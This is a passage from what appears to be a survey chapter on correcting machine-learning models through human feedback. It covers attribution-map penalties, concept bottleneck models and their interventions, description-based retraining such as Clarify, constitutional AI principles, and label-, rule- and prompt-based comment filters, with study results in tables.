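The tissue classifier could compute its score as tanh(5 × stain), an S-shaped curve that ignores the glands. The score would be almost +1 for dark slides and almost −1 for pale ones, so it would fit every training label. The curve is nearly flat at those two points, with a slope of about 0.0009. The penalty squares this slope and multiplies it by λ₁, so even a λ₁ of 1,000 would add less than 0.001 to the loss. The map would show almost no reliance on the stain, but the classifier would still call every pale cancer benign, which a single counterexample would reveal.

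*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) analyses this weakness mathematically. For a simpler class of models, Heo, Piratla and colleagues show that flattening the slope at the training points makes a model ignore the irrelevant feature everywhere only if the model is very smooth overall. Forcing a network to be smooth also makes it less sensitive to the relevant features, because engineers can't limit the smoothing to the irrelevant ones. On photographs of plant leaves, the gradient penalty moved the model's attention from the background to only a small part of the leaf.

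Their alternative is to demand the right answer however the marked pixels change:

loss = ordinary loss + α × (worst loss from changing the marked pixels by up to κ)

κ limits the size of the change, and α sets the weight of the second term. Finding the exact worst case is impractical, so they tried three substitutes: averaging over random changes, following the gradient to search for a harmful change, and calculating an upper bound on the worst case. The random changes resemble CAIPI's counterexamples.

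They trained models on a harder version of the digits, in which the decoy fills half the image, on the leaves, where the background was the shortcut, and on skin lesions with coloured patches. The table gives accuracy on whichever group of images each model handled worst:

| Method | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
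| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for a harmful change | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Calculated limit | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search + gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Limit + gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Robust training with a search or a calculated limit beat the gradient penalty on all three, but on the digits neither approach worked well alone. Random changes work poorly when the marked region is large because they tend to cancel out. Heo and colleagues give an example with one slightly noisy relevant feature and D irrelevant features that each reveal the answer. Training with random changes gives the relevant feature a weight of K / (K + D), where a larger K means less noise. With K = 10, the weight falls from 0.5 with ten irrelevant features to 0.1 with ninety. The gradient penalty suppresses large regions better, which probably explains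 why the combination does so well.

The skin results look less reassuring by group:

| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Search + gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

Only benign lesions had patches, so the uncorrected model probably tended to predict cancer whenever a patch was missing. The corrections made the model rely less on the patch and reduced those false alarms, but it also missed more cancers, the error a doctor would care about most. The share of cancers missed rose from about 20% to 37% with the gradient penalty and to 30% with the combination. A user would need to see the results for each group before accepting such a correction.

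### Marking what matters instead

Tao and Shokri (2025) found in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that, with small training sets, the gradient penalty rarely beat training on labels alone. They argue that the label term and the penalty can pull the weights in opposite directions, and that a model that learns to avoid a wrong reason may not learn the right one.

In their method, the user marks a region that is sufficient to justify the label, such as the beak that distinguishes two similar species of blue bird. Training alternates between two stages:

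1. Train the whole network on the labels as usual.
2. Black out everything except the marked region and record the network's internal features for what remains. Then adjust one extra layer so that the features of the full image become more like these.

Because the second stage changes only the extra layer, it can't undo what the rest of the network learned from the labels.

In one experiment, Tao and Shokri trained networks to distinguish simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads. They then tested the networks on plain triangles and circles, which a network can classify only if it has learned the shape of the head.

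| Training drawings | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

Networks trained in two stages on the same 50 drawings also agreed with each other on 92.7% of test images, compared with 56.0% for networks trained on labels alone. But with 1,000 drawings, nine-tenths of them from one class, networks trained on labels alone did slightly better (83.4% against 82.5%).

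Marking regions also costs money. Tao and Shokri give prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box around a region, so an image that needs both costs four times as much as one that needs only a label. Their method needed between a third and a tenth as many images to reach the same accuracy, and it would save money only when it needed fewer than a quarter as many.

Tao and Shokri think people can state the right reason more easily than they can list every wrong one, while Friedrich and colleagues think wrong reasons are usually easier to point out. Which is easier depends on the task. A birdwatcher who knows that two species differ only in their beaks can mark the beak at once. A radiologist may not be able to outline everything in an X-ray that suggests pneumonia, but can easily cross out a hospital tag.

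### A 2026 test of maps against behaviour

The newest comparison, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), evaluates how a model's maps look separately from what the model does. Its images show clothes pasted onto photographic backgrounds, with one of three shortcuts added: a coloured square, a background that went with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. The garment's outline served as the user's mark.

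Two of the methods acted on the attribution map, either by penalising attribution outside the garment or by matching the map to the garment's outline. Another, called Sufficiency, also trained the model on the garment alone, with the rest of the image replaced by a plain colour.

| Type of method | Largest average gain in map score | Largest average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the map | 14 points | 1.6 points |
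| Trains on the garment alone | Smaller | 4.8 points |

The map score is the share of attribution that falls inside the garment, and accuracy is measured on test images with random shortcuts. Even these gains are best cases, because the researchers chose the strength of each correction based on accuracy on such images.

They measured reliance directly by showing each model the garment without the shortcut and the shortcut without the garment. Training on the garment alone shifted models most reliably towards the garment. It worked best for squares and for backgrounds that nearly always matched the label. It helped less with the colour cast, which, like the lighting in a photograph, also covers the garment, so a user can't outline it and cut it away.

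When the background shortcut was strongest, training on the garment alone improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the background, but all six kinds of map became worse at identifying the pixels that affected the model's answer.

These gains are far below the 31 points that Friedrich and colleagues reported for the gradient penalty on images of clothes. Dembinsky and colleagues average over weak shortcuts, which leave little to correct, and their backgrounds are photographs instead of plain black. They also mark everything outside the garment, not just the shortcut. Any of these could explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that penalties on maps work well for a small, known shortcut in a simple image but aren't reliable elsewhere. Altering or removing the marked part in the training data changes behaviour more directly.

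### When people draw the regions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from pre-existing masks. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) still uses ready-made outlines instead of a user's marks to test CAIPI and a penalty on attribution maps.

DeepFuse is an exception. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) built it for engineers, and in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* they asked 12 people who develop image networks to correct a gender classifier. Such a classifier may respond to a snowboard or a necktie instead of the person. DeepFuse detects which objects lie under the highlighted parts of each attribution map and groups the images by those objects. The user decides which objects are relevant and checks the system's assessment of whether the attention in each image is reasonable. Where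 it is unreasonable, DeepFuse suggests a better outline, which the user can accept or redraw. It then retrains the network on both the labels and the outlines.

Afterwards it sorts test images by whether the model's answer was right and whether its attention was reasonable. A right answer with unreasonable attention is a lucky guess, but it still counts as a success in ordinary accuracy.

Participants spent between 12 and 47 minutes inspecting and correcting the classifier. All 12 produced models that were more accurate, and had more reasonable attention, than a model retrained on labels alone. This is encouraging evidence that people can supply useful marks in a reasonable time. However, the software proposed the outlines, so the study is weaker evidence of how well people draw them unaided, and the participants were developers, not experts in some other field. Retraining also took at least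 a few hours, far longer than Crayons' target of three seconds, so Sun and colleagues ran the study over two days.

For text, the email experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues are still useful evidence because real participants named the words, and this helped the weak classifier more than correcting labels did. Marking words is easier than marking pixels because each word has a meaning by itself.

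### Marking a span in an answer

A user can also mark part of a model's output. Suppose a chatbot writes, "An adult herring gull has pink legs and a black bill." The legs are right, but the bill should be yellow. Marking the word "black" identifies the error for training, which rejecting the whole answer would not do.

A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so training can treat each word separately. A gradient step of size 1 against a word lowers its log-odds by 1 minus its probability. If the model gave "pink" a probability of 0.8 and "black" 0.6, the step lowers the log-odds of "pink" by 0.2 and of "black" by 0.4.

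| Feedback | "Pink" | "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User rejects the whole answer | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| User marks only "black" | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Rejecting the whole answer also makes the model less likely to repeat a true statement. If a long answer had one wrong word, most of the training signal would apply to words that were fine. Words share weights in a real network, so marking only "black" as wrong could still affect "pink", but training would no longer directly make "pink" less likely.

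Marking a span of text avoids the problem with attribution maps because the penalty applies directly to the words the user objected to. But the mark doesn't show why the user objected. They may have marked "black" because the colour is wrong, or because the question was about young gulls. Replacing it with "yellow" gives more information, since training can then raise the probability of the right word as well as lower that of the wrong one. Users also can't mark something important that the chatbot left out.

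## Correcting by concept

Someone who marks a bird's feet in a photograph may mean that the feet are webbed, that they are pink or that mud is hiding them. Refine-by-concept removes this ambiguity because the person names the property. SMILY's sliders let people do this for one search at a time. Naming a property can also change a classifier's answer, and some systems keep the correction for later cases.

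### From input to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from its predictions of named properties. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks and wrote it as two functions:

concepts ĉ = g(x), answer ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, g is the network that predicts the concepts, and f turns those predictions into an answer. To build such a model, they took an ordinary network, resized one layer to hold one number per concept, and added a loss that penalizes wrong concept predictions. Every training image therefore needs concept labels as well as an answer. One of their models used ten concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes.

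They trained the two parts in three ways:

| Scheme | How g learns | How f learns |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | From the true concepts | From the true concepts |
| Sequential | From the true concepts, before f | From g's predictions |
| Joint | Together with f, on answer loss + λ × concept loss | Together with g, on the same loss |

Suppose the birdwatcher's classifier uses three concepts:

score = 2 × webbed feet − 1 × dark plumage + 1 × hooked bill − 1

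For a gull in long grass, g predicts 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The score is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.45, so the output is "not gull". The birdwatcher can see a webbed foot between the stems and sets the first concept to 1. The score becomes 2 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.2, the probability rises to 0.77 and the output changes to "gull". The correction is temporary, so the next gull in long grass will need the same override.

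On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale with four grades. The independent scheme gained most when every concept was corrected, because its f was trained on true concept values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. When λ was too small, g's outputs no longer matched their concepts well, and replacing them with true values slightly increased the error.

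The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the birds, an ordinary network misidentified the species in 17.5% of images, compared with 19.9% for the bottleneck model trained jointly and 24.0% for the one trained independently. But when Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network was wrong on 62.7% of images and the bottleneck models on 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as a red wing, so no single background predicts it well.

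### Which concept to ask about first

Nobody wants to check 112 attributes per photograph. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared rules for choosing the order. The simplest asks about the concept whose probability is closest to one half. Another asks about the concept whose true value would change the answer most, on average:

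priority = (1 − ĉ) × D(answer if absent, answer now) + ĉ × D(answer if present, answer now)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the gull in the grass, the two rules disagree:

| Concept | Prediction | p(gull) if absent | p(gull) if present | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.092 |
| Dark plumage | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
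| Hooked bill | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.029 |

The uncertainty rule starts with the bill. The expected-change rule starts with the feet, because their weight is twice as large.

On the bird photographs, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the most uncertain concepts came first. On images of skin disease, the expected-change rule did best, though its lead over random order was smaller. This rule needs more computing because the system has to try both values of every concept, but running f takes little time compared with consulting an expert.

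Some concepts take longer to check than others. The CooP rule in *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) scores each concept by a weighted sum of its uncertainty, the expected change in the answer and the effort of checking it. The person can also edit the image instead of the concept's value. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a detector misses the dots in an image, and the user digitally enhances the dots until the detector finds them.

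### Making an override last

The direct way to keep an override is to turn it into training data. The photograph of the gull in the grass joins the training set with the label "webbed feet: 1", and g learns from it. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, tried a memory that needs no retraining:

1. When someone overrides a concept, save the override with the embedding of that image.
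2. For each new image, find the nearest saved embedding.
3. If it lies within a set distance, apply the same override.
4. If not, leave the model's predictions alone.

If the distance is too generous, a crow in long grass will also get webbed feet. Steinmann and colleagues therefore chose the largest distance at which the reused overrides did not lower accuracy on labelled images. These are the shares of right answers in their tests:

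| Task | No overrides | Memory | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, altered photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Odd or even digit, few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even digit, misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

On the bird photographs that matched a saved mistake, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. Since overall accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, the memory must have applied to roughly one photograph in twenty. Retraining did better on two of the three tasks, probably because it also changes g's predictions for images that resemble no saved mistake. But the memory takes effect immediately, and deleting an entry undoes a bad override.

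### What happens when people change the concepts

Nearly all the evidence on overrides is simulated. In the experiments above, a program looked up the correct value of each concept and inserted it. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points from adding one concept to an image's caption, in a test labelled "human intervention". But a program chose that concept using the image's true class, so the edit gave away part of the answer.

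In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. Seven participants changed the model's concept values, 93 times in all, and 14 of the changes altered its answer. About half of the changes looked like corrections, and the rest looked like experiments, in which people moved a value partway or tried several values to see what would happen. Participants who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time, but with so few people the study could have missed even a sizeable difference.

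In a second study, 104 people played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Of the 52 who could change concepts, 23 did, but accuracy again did not improve significantly. Changes often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answers. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models mostly did not depend on the concepts people chose to adjust.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran much larger studies, with 705 participants. One group of studies' participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". The others told apart two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received one of four kinds of help:

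| Help | Right answers, emails | Right answers, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts the person could change | 83% | 83% |

Participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and on the emails, 22% and 9%. But more than a third of the participants who could change concepts never did.

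People were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of those for which they didn't. On the emails there was no such difference. Bogani and colleagues think the sparrow result suggests that interaction helps when the concepts are easy to see and the task is hard. They acknowledge that the people who used the controls may have been more attentive, but reply that leaving out the inactive participants raised accuracy only on the sparrows, whereas greater attention should have helped with the emails too. That is a fair point, but only the kind of help was randomly assigned, and people chose for themselves whether to use the controls. When the randomly assigned groups are compared, people who could change the concepts were one percentage point more accurate on the sparrows than people who could only see them, and no more accurate on the emails.

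### Numbers that carry more than their name

One reason an override can fail is leakage, where a concept's number also carries information unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

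The probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. One image might get 0.04 and another 0.001, and a later network can use that difference even though both mean "no". When a person overwrites the probability with 0 or 1, this information is lost. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts can increase the error for this reason.

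*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage, in which the model's concepts carry extra information about the answer or about other concepts. It finds more leakage when training puts little weight on getting the concepts right. Accuracy alone does not reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the answer. If the model's versions of those concepts predict the answer better than their true values do, they leak.

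The obvious remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before computing the answer. This removes the fine differences and usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together contain a surprising amount of information about an image.

### When the needed concept is missing

Leakage often supplies information about concepts missing from the model's list. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the answer depended on three unrelated concepts, but the model represented only two. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two gave a score of 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.999 because joint training had encoded information about the third concept in the values of the other two. A user would see only two concepts and have no way to correct the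 third.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so models should have a controlled way to use other information. In one experiment, a bird classifier restricted to 22 named concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. Another that also had 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about equally well.

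Extra numbers can make overrides useless, because f may learn to ignore the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this with another term in the loss:

loss = answer loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × (answer loss with every named concept set to its true value)

The last term rewards a model for giving the right answer after a full set of overrides. An override does not change the unnamed numbers, so they keep their information. With this term, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs that counted most towards a species were also in the restricted model's top five, compared with 2.0 without it.

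Koh and colleagues had warned that a side route around the concepts prevents clean overrides, because it may carry the same concept the user is trying to change. Espinosa Zarlenga's results show that training can largely prevent this, but not what else the unnamed numbers contain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that these numbers may let in spurious features but regards this as a problem of neural networks in general. It still matters to the birdwatcher, because one of the 500 numbers could represent water and the birdwatcher would have no control for turning it down. Adding "water" to the named concepts would provide one, but would require labelling the training photographs again.

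### Concepts that move together

A standard bottleneck model treats its concepts as unrelated, so confirming webbed feet leaves the prediction for the bill at 0.4, even if most web-footed birds in the training set have hooked bills. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, links the concepts through a set of profiles, which are typical combinations that the model learns without labels. A correction changes the weight of each profile by Bayes' rule:

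new weight = old weight × probability of the confirmed value under that profile ÷ the total over all profiles

Two profiles are enough to reproduce the predictions for the gull in the grass:

| | Seabird profile | Land-bird profile | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Webbed feet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hooked bill, before | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Weight after confirming webbed feet | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
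| Hooked bill, after | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the bill at 0.6, the score rises to 1.4 instead of 1.2, so one correction does some of the work of two.

After five corrections per photograph, Park's model identified 96.9% of birds. An earlier method that also links concepts reached 87.5%, and a standard model with yes-or-no concepts reached 76.8%. These figures are probably higher than they would be with human corrections, because a program supplied the corrections from labels that are identical for all birds of a species. Bogani and colleagues point out that a bird photographed from behind can still have the label "striped breast". Five such corrections give the model a lot of information about the species, including details a person couldn't see in the photograph.

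Linking concepts can also produce changes the user didn't ask for. If the bird is a duck, confirming its webbed feet wrongly raises the prediction for a hooked bill and pushes the answer further towards "gull". In Park's tests on everyday objects, the earlier method lost accuracy after the first few corrections because it moved related concepts too far. Park replies that the exact calculation moves each concept only as much as the training data justify, and that any value a person has set stays fixed. The birdwatcher can therefore correct the bill prediction too, provided the screen shows that it has changed.

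### Describing a fault in words

Most image classifiers have no concept layer, but *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lets people correct such a model by describing its mistakes. The screen shows images from one class, with those the model got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The user types a few words describing what the wrong ones have in common, such as "forest". CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same embedding space, then measures how well each image matches the words. The user sees which images match and how well the description separates mistakes from successes, and can try other words.

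Clarify uses the final description to split that class's training images into those that match and those that don't. It then retrains the last layer of the network on

loss = the larger of (average loss on matching images, average loss on the others)

Suppose there are 100 photographs of gulls. The 95 at sea have an average loss of 0.1 and the five on land an average loss of 2. Ordinary training minimizes the average over all 100, which is 0.195, and this can be low even when the loss on the land gulls is high. Clarify instead minimizes the larger of the two group averages, which is 2, so it trains only on the five land gulls until their average loss falls to that of the sea gulls. At first, each land gull counts twenty times as much as in ordinary training.

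Lee and colleagues recruited 26 non-experts online. Each worked with two classifiers, one that separated land birds from water birds and one that recognised blond hair in celebrity photographs. They took an average of 2.7 minutes per classifier. The "worst group" below is the combination of class and spurious feature on which a model was least accurate, such as water birds on land.

| Training | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Hair, worst group | Hair, average |
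|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Labels only, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean of participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group label for every image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

On the hair task, a few minutes of typing achieved most of what labelling the group of every image would. On the bird task, the typical participant raised accuracy on the worst group by 6.4 points but lowered average accuracy by 11.9, a trade many users would not accept. The results also use each person's best description, judged by accuracy on the worst group, and a user without group labels couldn't pick it that way.

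Lee and colleagues then tried Clarify on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and wrote the descriptions themselves. They found 31 groups of images on which a standard model did badly. For instance, it recognised sliding doors inside buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The retrained model still misclassified most images in these groups, but the correction required no new images.

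### Turning advice into examples

LIMEADE, which Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, developed, accepts advice about a feature even when nobody can see inside the model. It only needs to be able to retrain it:

1. A simpler model explains one prediction with features people can understand, such as words or parts of a picture.
2. The user marks one feature as a sign for or against the answer.
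3. The system finds or makes other items that have this feature and labels them all accordingly.
4. It gives more weight to the items most similar to the original one.
5. It adds these pseudo-examples to the training set and retrains the model.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a skier "skateboarding", and the user marks the skis as evidence against that label. LIMEADE finds the 50 image parts most similar to the skis and adds the pictures they come from as examples of "not skateboarding". One piece of advice therefore produces 50 labels that nobody has checked.

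Simulated advice significantly improved twenty image classifiers that had only a few labelled examples, but the benefit may shrink as labels accumulate. A public website that recommends research papers also used LIMEADE, and people who tried it felt more in control and trusted the system more. However, in a simulation based on the site's records, advice was not significantly better than labelling a similar number of extra papers. Advice also narrowed later explanations, which had room on the screen for only a few terms, so users had fewer new terms to comment on.

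### When a word means something else

A named concept helps only if the person and the system apply the name to the same things. A computer scientist who asks LIMEADE for more papers on "BERT" means a language model, but in biology papers BERT is often a gene, so LIMEADE gives more weight to papers similar to the one the user was reading. In Clarify, typing "red" may fail to pick out the red squares because of how CLIP matches words to images. The user can see the failure and try "crimson" or "red square" instead.

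The mismatch is harder to notice when it is already in the training labels. Park trained models for everyday objects on concept labels that CLIP produced, and notes that these labels may not reflect what an individual image contains. Setting such a concept to 1 moves the model towards whatever CLIP matched with the word. The best check is to show the user images that score high and low on a concept before offering a control for it. It also helps to choose concepts that people can easily see and to name them clearly. Bogani and colleagues renamed some of theirs to make them less ambiguous. People can also be unsure whether a concept is present, which is one source of inconsistent feedback.

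### Written principles for language models

Developers also correct language models by naming properties. With a written principle such as "prefer the less harmful answer", they ask for less of one property in every conversation. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. Developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chooses which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers train a reward model on these choices. As with LIMEADE, a short statement about a property becomes many labelled examples and makes a lasting correction.

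In the same project, the researchers also corrected the principles themselves. Some of the trained models had become harsh towards users who asked for harmful things, or added stock phrases of comfort to most of their answers. Following the interactive cycle, but at the slower pace of model development, the researchers rewrote several principles to favour less accusatory, more measured answers.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. It explains the reasons for its guidance because Anthropic expects a model that has learned a principle's purpose to apply it better in unforeseen situations. Claude models also use the document to write and rank training examples. The meaning of words is again a problem, because the model's own reading of "harsh" determines which answers count as harsh. Developers can check that reading, much as Clarify's users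 check theirs, by looking at which answers the model ranks as harsh before training on the rankings.

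## Choosing which kind of correction to ask for

A user who finds a chatbot's answers too harsh could label the harsh ones, mark the harsh words or write "be less harsh" in the prompt. These corrections take different amounts of effort and give the model different information. A few studies have given people several forms of correction for the same task, but in most of them the software also changed with the form of correction.

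### Labels, rules and prompts for the same filter

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments. Participants imagined that their videos about gun control had gone viral and that they could remove any comments they disliked. Each person first labelled 100 comments "keep" or "remove" as a test set, then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order.

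| Form | What the user did | What applied it to new comments |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Marked comments "keep" or "remove" | A small classifier, which also chose uncertain comments to ask about |
| Rules | Listed words a comment must or must not contain | Word matching, with suggestions for similar words |
| Prompts | Described unwanted comments, with examples if they wished | A 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 |

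Prompts produced the best filters as measured by F1, the combination of precision and recall also used to test MOCHA.

| Minutes spent | F1 lead of prompts over labels | F1 lead of prompts over rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.159 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| 15 | 0.141 | 0.105 |

But accuracy was practically the same for all three. On average, participants wanted 35 of their 100 test comments removed. Recall was 0.232 higher with prompts than with rules, or about eight more of those 35 comments. Since accuracy did not change, the prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that participants wanted to keep. This trade raises F1 because F1 leaves out the comments that the filter rightly kept. Some users would not consider it an improvement. One participant was happy to lose a few good posts, since there would always be others, but another wanted to go on seeing even "really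 crazy" comments to avoid an echo chamber.

Prompt filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average and improved little after that. Precision stalled with both prompts and rules. Participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of putting in the extra thought needed to narrow what they had already written. The rule filters were still catching up when time ran out, so a longer session might have reduced the prompt filters' lead further.

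Which form people found easiest depended on what they had in mind:

- **A feeling they could not define.** These participants preferred labels, because they could recognise an unwanted comment without having to explain it. Participants also rated labelling as less demanding and less frustrating than writing rules or prompts.
- **A clear, general preference**, such as no calls for violence. Prompts were easiest here, since GPT-4 could work from ten words where a rule might need a thousand. Labelling was frustrating when few of the comments shown were violent.
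- **A single topic or event.** One participant said they would use rules to avoid news of a bombing that affected them personally. A short word list does this without removing comments about similar subjects.

When participants ranked the tools for everyday use, no tool was significantly more popular than the others. People read far fewer comments while building a filter with prompts (53) than with rules (127) or labels (133), which is an advantage if the comments are upsetting.

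Refining a prompt was harder than writing one. GPT-4 tended to apply descriptions broadly, and participants struggled to make it separate real threats from comments that only used the word "shoot". Some gave up on general descriptions and wrote lists of forbidden words, or pasted in comments that the filter had got wrong. One participant pasted in an unwanted comment, and the filter still let it through.

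Each form of correction used different software, so the study can't show how much of the difference was due to the form. GPT-4 might have learned more from 133 labels than the small classifier did.

### Definitions or examples for the same language model

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, avoid that problem by giving the same language models either written definitions or labelled examples. The models sorted sentences from party manifestos, news reports of protests and reports of political violence. For each new text, the system found the most similar texts that people had already labelled and put 8 to 20 of them in the prompt. These are the F1 scores for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B:

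| What the prompt contained | Manifestos (49 categories) | Protests (8) | Violence (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.443 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
| Definitions | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Similar labelled examples | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |

Examples clearly beat definitions on two of the tasks, and adding definitions to the examples did not help. But the examples have to be relevant, because randomly chosen ones made the results worse. On the two tasks with large gains, copying the most common label among the retrieved texts, without a language model, achieved 74–93% of the improvement. Retrieval requires a good stock of labelled texts, which someone building a filter in 15 minutes doesn't have.

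Mishra and colleagues also swapped the definitions, so that "rally", for instance, might be defined as a different kind of protest. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, gave the answer required by the new definitions in only 3–13% of cases and the answer that fit the original meaning in 21–56%. Models followed the new definitions much more often when the examples were relabelled to match. A user who gives a common word an unusual meaning should therefore supply examples as well as a definition. Swapping whole meanings is an extreme test, though, and models may handle small changes better. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may follow definitions more closely.

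A user may not need many examples. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) reports that prompts with one example did much better than prompts with none, and that more than a few examples brought little or no further benefit. Prompted models came close to conventionally trained classifiers but usually did not beat them, so labels are still a good choice for anyone who has plenty. Longer instructions are not a reliable substitute. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), adding relevant context to a prompt did not steadily raise accuracy, and the best set-up varied by task and model.

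### Labels first, then words

Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, followed up the comment-filter study with a tool that combines the forms:

1. The user writes a short description and labels 20 comments. The system runs a language model on each comment five times, with the comments in a different order each time, and favours those on which the runs disagree.
2. The system drafts a prompt with an overall description, a list of things to catch and a list of things to leave alone.
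3. The user picks a mistake and edits the system's explanation of it, or picks a pattern that the system has found in several mistakes.
4. The system proposes a change to one entry in the lists, and the user accepts or rejects it.

Sixteen people compared this with an automatic method that rewrote the prompt using only their original labels. All 16 preferred steering the changes themselves, but they found it mentally demanding. The two methods performed about equally well on comments the participants had labelled. Steering raised recall but hardly changed precision, which was also the weakness in the earlier study.

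Participants liked choosing which mistakes to fix. One cared more about catching xenophobic comments than merely mean ones. They could also change a label they no longer agreed with, whereas the automatic method kept fitting the filter to it. A test that counts every mistake equally would miss some of these benefits. Participants may also have thought more highly of a filter simply because they had worked on it.

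The same approach can help people who prefer rules. *DALL* (2026) describes a labelling tool in which users write rules and a language model suggests additions. Participants said the suggestions helped when they could not work out a rule for a difficult case.

### From a yes or no to a full sentence

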